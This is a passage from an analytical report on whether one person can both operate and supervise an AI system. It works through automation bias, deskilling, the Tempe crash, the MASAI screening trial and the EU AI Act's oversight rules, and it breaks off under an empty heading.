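An operator knows the details of the case. In Gaube and colleagues' insulin pump example, the patient compares the pump's doses with physical symptoms, recent meals and exercise. The pump's logs may not record the exercise or an illness, so a clinician who reads them at a quarterly review may not know why a dose was wrong. An operator's main weakness is that they see only their own cases and often never learn how those cases turned out.

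A domain expert who doesn't operate the system, such as a senior radiologist who audits reports, has the same professional knowledge as the operators and can compare their work, but has less context and may not know where to look. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The groups often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Their experience was better when they looked for points the AI was likely to have awarded wrongly, given its strengths and weaknesses, or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops were small and didn't measure hit rates, but they suggest that knowing a subject well isn't enough to know where an AI system is likely to fail.

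A specialist in AI failures can spot general warning signs, such as confidence scores that are too high, inputs unlike the training data, or a change after a software update. In radiology, the specialist might see that a tool for detecting bleeds raised a third fewer alerts after the hospital replaced a scanner. But the specialist would have to ask a radiologist whether the tool now misses bleeds or there were just fewer bleeds that month.

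Sterz and colleagues list domain expertise and training in oversight as separate aids to effective supervision. One person can have both. A radiologist well trained in AI failures may know much of what an operator and a specialist know, but the training wouldn't give them access to other people's cases.

People affected by a system can also know things that its supervisors don't. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk in which Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described how users of online platforms expose harms that formal audits often miss, particularly harms to marginalised communities. This is a good reason for supervisors to read complaints, but it doesn't show that operators make good auditors, because these users are members of the public, not employees who operate a system at work.

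### Six risks and who can see them

The table below applies these differences to six common risks. It draws on the signals that Gaube and colleagues list for hiring and radiology, but the ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Risk | Operator | Domain expert who does not operate the system | Specialist in AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wrong output | Usually: has the case, its context and the skill to judge it | Usually, but only in the cases they review, and often late | Seldom: cannot judge the answer without help |
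| Unusual case | Often: sees that the case is odd, but may not know that the tool handles such cases badly | Often, if the file records what was odd | Sometimes: can compare the input with the training data |
| Unfairness between groups | Rarely: sees too few cases, but may notice a cause | With data on many cases | With data on many cases and a standard of fairness |
| Drift | Rarely: the change is slow and people get used to it | Sometimes: can compare audits over time | Usually: tracks inputs and performance over time |
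| Technical fault | If the system stops or produces nonsense | Rarely | Usually: sees logs, processing times and IT tickets |
| Operator misuse | Poorly: would have to notice their own habits | Usually: can review the operator's decisions | Partly: sees instant approvals in the logs, but not whether they were reasonable |

Operators may not notice every technical fault. If the head-CT tool crashes, every radiologist in the department knows within minutes. But Gaube and colleagues also mention scans that never reach the AI server. Such a scan gets no flag, and on a busy worklist may look exactly like one the tool has checked and found clear. To tell them apart, the operator would need either a separate "not analysed" label or a colleague who compares the number of scans taken with the number processed.

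An operator's skill can hide drift. A radiologist who corrects each wrong finding protects patients, but may come to see frequent corrections as normal. Unless someone counts the corrections, a doubling since spring will go unnoticed.

The specialist's dashboard can also miss errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that aggregate figures can hide clinically meaningful ones. A tool's overall accuracy could stay the same while it gets better at detecting obvious bleeds and worse at detecting subtle, dangerous ones. A supervisor who works from averages therefore can't replace someone who reads individual scans.

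For anyone considering combining the roles, the most useful distinction in the table is between risks that call for more information and risks that call for another person. An operator with training, time and data from the whole office could watch for drift or unfairness. Misuse calls for another person because the operator would be checking their own conduct, and better data only partly solves that. An independent supervisor also matters when the operator would have to admit an earlier mistake.

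### How many cases it takes to see unfairness

Suppose a system approves 60 percent of applicants from group A and 54 percent from group B. An operator sees 100 cases from each group, while a supervisor sees 5,000 from each.

To find out whether chance could explain the gap, divide it by its standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies from sample to sample. With the overall approval rate at 57 percent, the calculation is:

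z = (0.60 − 0.54) ÷ √(0.57 × 0.43 × (1/n + 1/n))

Here n is the number of cases from each group. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above about 2.

| | Operator | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from each group | 100 | 5,000 |
| Approvals | 60 and 54 | 3,000 and 2,700 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.0 percentage points | 1.0 percentage point |
| z | About 0.9 | About 6 |

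The operator can't tell this gap from chance, however attentive or expert they are. If the system's true rates were 60 percent for group A and 54 percent for group B, about one operator in five would see group B do as well as group A or better. A person would need about 1,070 cases from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

The supervisor can see the gap because they have as many cases as fifty operators combined, not because they have a special talent. If the office sent the pooled figures to an operator who knew how to read them, that operator could see the gap too.

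Pooled data also produces false alarms. A supervisor who makes twenty such comparisons a week at the usual 5 percent significance level will see about one "significant" gap each week even if the system treats everyone alike. The supervisor, like the operator, therefore needs a threshold for acting.

An operator can still help detect unfairness, because its cause is sometimes visible in a single case. The hiring manager in Gaube and colleagues' example can listen to a recording, notice that the system mistranscribed an applicant's accented speech, and suspect that the score is too low. The manager doesn't know how many other applicants this affects, but can report the transcript so that the technician, who sees the group averages and may not know the cause, knows what to look for.

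### Unfair by what standard?

A six-point gap in approval rates may not be unfair. Suppose 60 percent of group A and 54 percent of group B qualify, and the system judges every applicant correctly. A supervisor who flags the gap is right if fairness means equal approval rates, but raises a false alarm if it means equal accuracy.

Langer and his co-authors therefore argue that anyone who studies the detection of unfairness must first choose a standard. An organisation must do the same before it can judge how well its supervisors detect unfairness. It should not leave the choice to whoever is on duty, since two supervisors with different standards would flag different outputs and both could be right.

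Under the AI Act, supervisors are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy, but a provider may have built a hiring system around its own idea of fairness. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether that idea would bind the deployer's supervisor. They add that the answer accepted as right can change over time, which makes it harder to prove that automation bias caused a supervisor's mistake. A deployer can at least ask the provider which standard it used, and record its own.

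### Experiments on domain expertise

Most of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, and it supports a modest version of the claim that domain experts are better at catching wrong outputs. The clearest case is the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists assigned each mammogram to a category on a standard scale, with a suggestion to guide them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

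| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures allow a rough signal detection analysis. A radiologist who gave the wrong category when the suggestion was right had departed from a correct suggestion, which is a false alarm. The false-alarm rates are therefore about 20, 19 and 18 percent. If correcting a wrong suggestion counts as a hit, d' comes to about 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. (The true values are probably somewhat higher, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category counts here as a miss.)

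So the most experienced radiologists were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious, but they still failed to correct more than half of the bad ones. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would also be unusually inaccurate, and people may be less alert with a better one.

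In some studies, experts reject AI advice more often, but they are not always right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their initial diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

| Clinicians | Accepted the AI's recommendation when they disagreed | Final diagnosis correct when they rejected it |
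|---|---|---|
| Professors | 65.8% (50 of 76) | 42.3% (11 of 26) |
| Senior residents | 84.0% (157 of 187) | 46.7% (14 of 30) |
| Junior residents | 79.7% (188 of 236) | 16.7% (8 of 48) |

The professors were the most willing to reject the AI's recommendations, but they did no better than the senior residents when they rejected them, though there were too few rejections to show a difference between the two groups. When clinicians of any rank accepted the recommendation, the final diagnosis was correct 95.9 percent of the time. With a system this accurate, a supervisor who overrides it often will do more harm than good unless the overrides are well chosen.

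*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) found a similar problem among doctors examining Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16 percent of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct initial decision when the AI's suggestion was also correct, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.042). It is hard to see why an expert would do this, but the result counts against assuming that more expertise always means fewer false alarms.

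A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), found 34 studies that examined expertise. AI assistance helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine of them, helped experts more in two, and helped non-experts more in six. These results show how much people gain from AI, not how well they catch its errors, since a novice can gain a great deal from a good system by accepting everything it suggests.

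Long experience with a system may not correct the problem either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. One likely reason is that people tend to infer causation when a supposed cause and a good outcome are both common. If an AI system often recommends a treatment and most patients recover anyway, the treatment will seem to work. To check whether it does, a doctor would have to compare these patients with similar patients who didn't get the treatment, but an operator who follows the system's recommendations has few of those.

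### Experiments on knowledge of AI

There is less evidence on whether knowing about AI helps people detect its errors. The best measurement comes from a related task. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested how well analysts could tell real images from AI-generated ones before and after training. A signal detection analysis suggests that training improved this ability, because sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003) while the threshold for answering "AI" changed by a statistically insignificant 0.12. The threshold matters because the training session used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could have taught the analysts just to answer "AI" more often.

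In the example of 10,000 decisions, if training raised the specialist's d' by 0.36 and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5 percent, the hit rate would rise from 40 to about 54 percent. The specialist would catch 108 errors instead of 80, still well short of the operator's 160. The gain might not carry over, though, because spotting a fake photograph is a different skill from spotting a wrong benefits decision.

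A simple warning seems to do less. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93 percent of participants who had read a warning reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6 percent of those who had not. Among those who noticed errors, the two groups' estimates of the error rate did not differ significantly (24.4 and 20.5 percent). Participants answered from memory at the end of the task, so the experiment shows that a warning makes people more aware of errors in general, but not that it helps them pick out the wrong outputs.

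### Experiments on unfair outputs

People who know a system is biased may still not act on that knowledge. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a Joint Research Centre experiment on hiring and lending that tested this. The researchers divided participants from Italy and Germany into three groups: one decided alone, one had recommendations from a "fair" AI, and one had recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account. Each participant chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well.

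The researchers told the participants which kind of AI they had. They also warned the third group that relying on the generic AI could lead to discrimination, and showed how much weight it gave to each characteristic. Participants were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians.

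In terms of the three preconditions, the cue was available and hard to overlook. The problem lay in how participants interpreted it or what they wanted to do about it. They often overrode both systems, but their overrides partly reflected their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, they asked for better guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this study that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is fair for people who make the decisions themselves. But nobody had the separate job of examining hundreds of decisions for bias, so the experiment can't show whether such a supervisor would have done better.

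How people receive the information may matter. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested visual explanations that show an AI's potential ethnic bias as a person makes a parole judgement, and found that fairness improved. The paper also describes a marked gap in knowledge about how awareness of AI bias affects decisions, which a single study of parole doesn't close.

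### What the experiments have not compared

None of these experiments compared the hits and false alarms of operators, outside domain experts and specialists in AI failures on the same outputs. The operator's advantage on single cases is plausible, and the mammogram results support it, but its size is unknown. The 40 percent hit rate assigned to the specialist in the invented example could be far too low for a specialist who has worked alongside radiologists for years.

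The experiments are also short, and participants mostly judged one case at a time, so the results can't show how well anyone detects drift over six months or how often a supervisor notices that operators have stopped reading the files. For these risks, the argument for a separate supervisor depends mainly on who has the data and on the difficulty of checking one's own work. Simple arithmetic shows that one operator handles too few cases to detect unfairness between groups, but nobody has shown that a supervisor with enough cases will reliably act on the findings.

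## One person or two: what the evidence shows

The usual argument for a separate supervisor is that operators supervise their own AI-assisted work poorly and that a second person fixes this. Each claim needs its own test, because a colleague looking at the same screen under the same pressure may do no better than the operator. There is decent evidence that operators miss errors, but weaker evidence that a second person catches them. Whether the second person does so depends on what they see and whether they feel responsible for finding errors.

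### What helps an operator and what gets in the way

Operators have an advantage in oversight because their work keeps them active. Oversight often involves long periods of passive watching, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to this because they struggle to stay vigilant. A caseworker who has to decide every claim deals with each ranking as part of the job, while a colleague who only watches the rankings can easily lose focus. If the system fails suddenly, whoever takes over has to understand the situation at that moment, and the operator is most likely to understand it.

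Reliance on the system can cancel out this advantage. A caseworker who accepts the ranking without reading the file is present but hardly engaged. Alberdi et al. (2009) describe how this can happen even to experts. If a tool that highlights targets on a radar screen fails to highlight one, an experienced operator may miss a target they would have spotted without the tool.

How much people rely on a system depends on how the work is set up as well as on who does it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of AI risks, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. An employer can change all three without hiring anyone.

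Production targets push operators to accept AI outputs quickly, and Gaube and colleagues list such targets among the incentives that undermine oversight. A separate supervisor escapes this pressure only if the organisation measures their work differently, which the organisation running Robodebt did not do for its reviewers.

### When an operator makes a good system worse

People can also supervise a system badly by relying on it too little. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes this problem. It draws on work by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues (2025) on highly reliable decision aids, and on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone.

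The relevant experiments compare the performance of the person alone, the person with the aid, and the aid alone. When the aid is more accurate than the person, it usually improves the person's decisions, but the two together often do worse than the aid alone. In-Mind reports this pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and the detection of fake reviews. In baggage screening, it appeared among both novices and experts.

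In one study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60 percent of the time and the AI system about 80 percent. A radiologist who works with such a system has to decide which fifth of its answers to reject, usually with little evidence.

The article suggests that people override good advice partly because they underestimate the system and partly because they need to feel useful. If so, telling operators that they are now supervisors too could lead them to override good advice more often, because some will feel that a supervisor who never intervenes isn't doing the job.

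In the invented example of 10,000 decisions, the operator flags 160 of the AI system's 200 errors, along with 490 correct decisions. The outcome depends on what happens to these 650 flagged decisions:

| | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 200 |
| The operator reverses every flagged decision | 530 (40 missed and 490 spoiled) |
| Someone re-examines every flagged decision and gets it right | 40 |

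An operator who catches four errors in five can therefore more than double the number of wrong decisions. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed error is 18 times as bad as a correct decision reversed by mistake, total harm falls from 3,600 units with no intervention to 1,210 with the overzealous operator, so the operator is still well worth having.

Judging by the last row of the table, a second person could usefully re-examine just the 650 flagged decisions, an option people often overlook. This takes far less work than rereading all 10,000 and prevents most of the damage from bad overrides, but it doesn't catch the 40 errors that the operator never flagged.

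### Losing the skill to supervise

Even a careful operator may become a worse supervisor over time. If an AI system does the difficult part of a task, the operator practises that part less and may lose the skill needed to notice the system's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer.

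Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting such growths in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on, so the doctors regularly worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

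The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the change (226 of 795) and in 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for differences between patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

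In the months after the change, the doctors' detection rate with the tool was 25.3 percent. The tool seems helpful when that rate is compared with the 22.4 percent the same doctors achieved without it, but not when compared with the 28.4 percent they achieved before it was introduced, although the second difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI because exposure to it has already weakened the skills of the doctors in the comparison group.

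This does not prove a loss of skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The centres did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, so the patients and the pace of work may have changed. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good spell. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

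A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

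| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

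Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after doctors stop using the tool. That would be reassuring about the doctors' underlying skill but less so about supervision, since an operator who supervises a system normally keeps using it. The Polish study is closer to that situation, though its design is weaker.

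Neither study tested whether doctors notice the AI's mistakes. Loss of skill is also a poor argument for a separate supervisor unless that supervisor gets more practice than the operator. A senior doctor who uses the same tool has the same loss of skill, and a manager who no longer examines patients may have a greater one.

### The Tempe crash

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is unusually relevant because the company had recently replaced two people with one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report describes both arrangements in detail.

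At first, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and recorded anything unusual, such as unexpected behaviour by the software. In September and October 2017, the company gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. A new tablet had made the recording simpler, and with one person per car, the company could run more cars.

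The car did the driving, so the safety driver was mainly a real-time supervisor. The recording was an operator's task, done with the system to help develop it. It required the driver to look away from the road occasionally, which made supervising harder.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

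The company had designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second at that point, in case of a false alarm, and to leave the driver to deal with the danger. No alert sounded during that second. The driver had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

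The driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB treats her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop properly monitoring a system that rarely fails. The company's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB says that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

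The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It also blamed the company for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. It concluded that removing the second person had increased the demands on the driver and taken away a layer of protection. A second person might have spotted the danger or reminded the driver to monitor the road, and it would have been harder for the driver to watch a television show with a colleague in the car.

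The company had another layer of supervision that could have revealed the problem, but hardly used it. Its Tempe centre employed 16 supervisors for 254 drivers, and a camera in each car filmed the driver, but the supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found that 18 drivers had broken its phone policy; it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at videos of the driver in the Tempe crash before it happened.

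When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again carried two people, and the one in the passenger seat was now explicitly assigned to act as a second monitor. The company also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, and added a chime that sounded when the driver looked away for several seconds. In the company's simulation of the crash, its updated software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

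The case is strong evidence against giving someone a dull monitoring job, adding a second task and then not checking their work, but weaker evidence for having a second person. One crash can't show how often pairs of drivers would have missed the same pedestrian, and the company changed so much afterwards that nobody could credit a better record to the extra person alone.

### Whether two people catch more than one

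Laboratory studies have examined that question directly, though with older forms of automation. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone on tasks that involved automated aids. Sometimes the aid failed to report a problem, and sometimes it gave an instruction that contradicted other available information. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss the unreported problems and to follow the wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed but did not help them notice unreported problems.

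One explanation is that both crew members rely on the same aid to warn them of problems. If it gives no warning, neither has a reason to look further.

Another explanation is that people make less effort when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. When two people monitor a system, each can reasonably expect the other to catch a failure, so neither looks properly. Cymek (2018) tested this in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, where participants monitored an automated system either alone or with a partner who had the same duty. Those with a partner checked the system less and detected fewer of its failures.

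These experiments are evidence against the simplest kind of second check, in which an organisation has two people check the same output and asks both to be careful. They don't show that all second checks are useless, because the participants shared one task and one source of information. The experiments didn't test auditors who work from different data and have to report their own findings.

A more recent experiment suggests that people may defer to AI even when they had no part in the original decision. In the study behind Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers had the chance to correct an unfairly harsh grade. They were significantly less likely to do so if they believed that an AI system had made the error. The teachers had not produced the grade themselves, so they had no mistake of their own to defend.

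This finding seems to conflict with In-Mind's account, in which people trust human advice more than the same advice from a machine, but the tasks differ. Someone who receives advice while making a decision can weigh it against their own opinion, whereas someone who reviews a machine's finished grade has to decide whether to change it and may assume the grade was given for a reason. If so, a separate supervisor who only reviews finished decisions could defer to the machine more than the operator does, though no experiment here compares the two.

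The EDPS points out that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. The same caution applies to adding a second human.

### The arithmetic of a second check

How much a second person adds depends mostly on whether they miss the same errors as the first. Suppose again that an operator misses 40 of 200 errors. The number left after a second check is:

errors left = 200 × operator's miss rate × second person's miss rate on the errors the operator missed

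The operator misses 20 percent of the 200 errors, which leaves 40. If the second person catches 60 percent of those, 16 remain. If the same AI cue that misled the operator also misleads the second person, who then catches only 20 percent, 32 remain.

| | Operator alone | With a second person who judges independently | With a second person misled by the same cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's misses caught | – | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
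| Errors left | 40 | 16 | 32 |
| Share of all errors caught | 80% | 92% | 84% |
| Decisions reread for each extra error caught | – | About 390 | About 1,170 |

The last row is for a second person who rereads the 9,350 decisions that the operator did not flag. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, this person would also flag about 466 correct decisions, or roughly 19 for each error caught by the independent checker and 58 for each one caught by the misled checker. The second check is less productive than the first because the operator has already removed most of the errors, including the easiest to catch.

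An organisation may not be able to tell from an ordinary test of ability which kind of checker it has. Suppose both checkers are tested on all 200 errors. The independent checker catches 60 percent of the 160 errors that the operator caught and 60 percent of the 40 that the operator missed, for a total of 120. The misled checker could catch 70 percent of the 160 and 20 percent of the 40, which is 112 plus 8, also 120. Both catch 60 percent overall, but the independent checker catches 24 of the errors that the operator missed, three times as many as the misled checker. The only way to tell them apart is to test them on errors that operators miss.

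The operator may also become less careful once someone else is checking, an effect known as social loafing. Suppose this raises the operator's misses from 40 to 60. An independent checker who catches 60 percent of them leaves 24, still far fewer than the 40 the operator would miss alone. A misled checker who catches 20 percent leaves 48, which is worse than having no checker.

The break-even point is easy to find. If the second person catches a share s of the operator's misses, the pair does better than the operator alone only while the operator's misses stay below:

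40 ÷ (1 − s)

With s at 60 percent, the operator's misses could rise to 100 before the second person stopped reducing errors. With s at 20 percent, they could rise only to 50, so ten extra misses would cancel the benefit. The checker may also become less careful. If the operator's misses rise to 60 and the checker catches 40 percent of them instead of 60 percent, 36 errors remain, and the organisation is paying a second person for four fewer errors than one careful operator would leave.

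These numbers are invented, and real catch rates vary from task to task, but they illustrate why independence matters more than the number of people checking. A second person is more likely to make different mistakes if they judge the case before seeing the AI's output or the operator's decision, or if they use information the operator didn't have. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches requires separate verification, presumably for this reason, but two people who compare the same blurred photograph with the same proposed match could still make the same mistake.

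### Breast screening with one reader or two

If second checks are expensive and find few errors, it makes sense to concentrate them where errors are most likely. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a version of this with about 106,000 women. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. For half of the women, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's score, and the system marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. The other half had the standard two readers without AI.

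Hernström and colleagues reported the detection and workload results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026. An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, after a woman has had a clear result. Some are new and others were missed at screening.

| | AI decides on one reader or two | Two readers without AI |
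|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 29 percent more detected cancers and 44 percent fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the new method was no worse.

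This is far better evidence than the laboratory studies or the Tempe crash, because the trial was large, randomised and run in ordinary practice, and it measured outcomes that matter to patients. It counts strongly against the idea that every AI-assisted decision needs a second human. Most women in the AI group had one reader, and the group as a whole did at least as well as the women who had two.

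The trial does not show that one person can both operate and supervise an AI system. It compared two complete arrangements, which differed in the AI's marks and scores as well as in the number of readers. No group had two radiologists read every scan with AI, so we can't tell how many more cancers a second reader would have found. The trial also wasn't designed to measure how often radiologists noticed that the AI was wrong. The second readers' job was to find cancer, not to monitor the AI.

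If the AI gives a low score to a scan with cancer, the scan loses its second reader, and the first may be falsely reassured. The interval-cancer results suggest that this did not increase missed cancers overall during the trial. But the system's performance could drift later, and interval cancers can take up to two years to appear. Even if one reader is enough for most scans, somebody would have to track scores, recalls and later cancers across the whole programme.

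## Deciding whether one person may hold both roles

One reader was enough for most scans in the Swedish screening trial, but the Tempe crash followed a decision to replace two people with one. An organisation therefore has to decide case by case whether one person may hold both roles. The main writers on human oversight all allow for this, though they disagree about how much weight to give an operator's approval.

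### Four positions

Gaube and colleagues allow one person to hold both roles, as long as the organisation has designated and trained that person for oversight. They also think that effective oversight may often require dividing the work among several people, but they don't specify when.

Baum and Laux agree that nothing forbids one person from holding both roles, but they treat the arrangement as a problem to manage. Since they don't count approval as oversight, the operator must also watch the process from outside, and they expect this to bring role conflicts, conflicts of interest and automation bias. The operator's familiarity with the work is an advantage, but it may weaken the critical distance a supervisor needs.

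Sometimes, however, the operator is the only plausible supervisor. Baum and Laux suggest that an organisation can then put an independent person at a higher layer of oversight, or design the system to show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They don't claim that either remedy removes the tension.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide the work by time and level rather than by person. They define control as acting before or during operation to prevent a failure, and oversight as work done afterwards or at the level of management and policy. They don't discuss combined roles directly, but under their definitions the same caseworker could exercise control by correcting today's ranking and oversight by searching last month's rankings for errors.

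A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It advises caution about letting a system act and reversing mistakes later, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to undo. The guide doesn't specify whether the validator should be someone other than the operator. In its example of a system that proposes amounts of family aid, the official who sets the amount also validates the proposal, so one person in effect holds both roles.

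### Where they disagree and where only the words differ

Much of the apparent disagreement is about vocabulary. Suppose again that the benefits tool drafts decision letters. The same three arrangements get different names:

| | A caseworker must approve each letter | A colleague can stop a letter before it goes out | A colleague reviews sent letters on Fridays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Real-time oversight | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight |
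| Baum and Laux | Part of the process; oversight only if the caseworker also monitors it from outside | Oversight, if the colleague is prepared and able to act | Oversight that corrects future letters |
| Manheim and Homewood | Control | Active oversight that triggers control | Oversight after the fact |
| AESIA | Human in the loop, usually recommended | Not clearly covered | Human on the loop, not particularly recommended |

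Manheim and Homewood illustrate the problem with a factory where people inspect the products of an automated line. The inspectors oversee the line if a manager describes the two as separate, but they control the output if the manager describes them as one system with people in the loop. The factory is the same under both descriptions, but Manheim and Homewood add that the label can affect how managers run it. This seems right, since inspectors who count as part of the line will probably report to whoever is responsible for its output.

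The term "human on the loop" causes similar confusion. Baum and Laux use it to include people who can stop an output before it takes effect, but AESIA uses it only for people who step in afterwards. AESIA's warning therefore doesn't obviously apply to the colleague who can stop a letter in time.

The sources disagree about approval. AESIA's recommendation depends on people validating outputs properly. Baum and Laux think that a person who is ready to step in may protect the public better than one who must approve everything and does so without judgement. They see the same contrast in EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing", and a token approval may seem enough to avoid that restriction. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which a token approval does not provide. Manheim and Homewood also warn that some systems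 include a person only as a formality.

They also differ on when it is acceptable to correct mistakes afterwards. Manheim and Homewood accept this when the cost of repair is low enough, as when a bank catches a fraud in time to reverse the payment. AESIA is much more reluctant to accept it in high-risk uses. The two views agree where the harm is permanent, but many high-risk decisions cause harm that is neither permanent nor always easy to repair. For example, an employer can still invite a wrongly rejected applicant a week later if the job is still open.

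The sources differ most on what to do when no arrangement works. AESIA concedes that high volumes often make it impossible to validate every action, but still recommends doing so for high-risk systems. Manheim and Homewood hold that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and that a deployer has to make the case that its supervision is sufficient for the risks. Their position is a better basis for a decision because it allows for the conclusion that nobody should use the system.

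### The four possible outcomes

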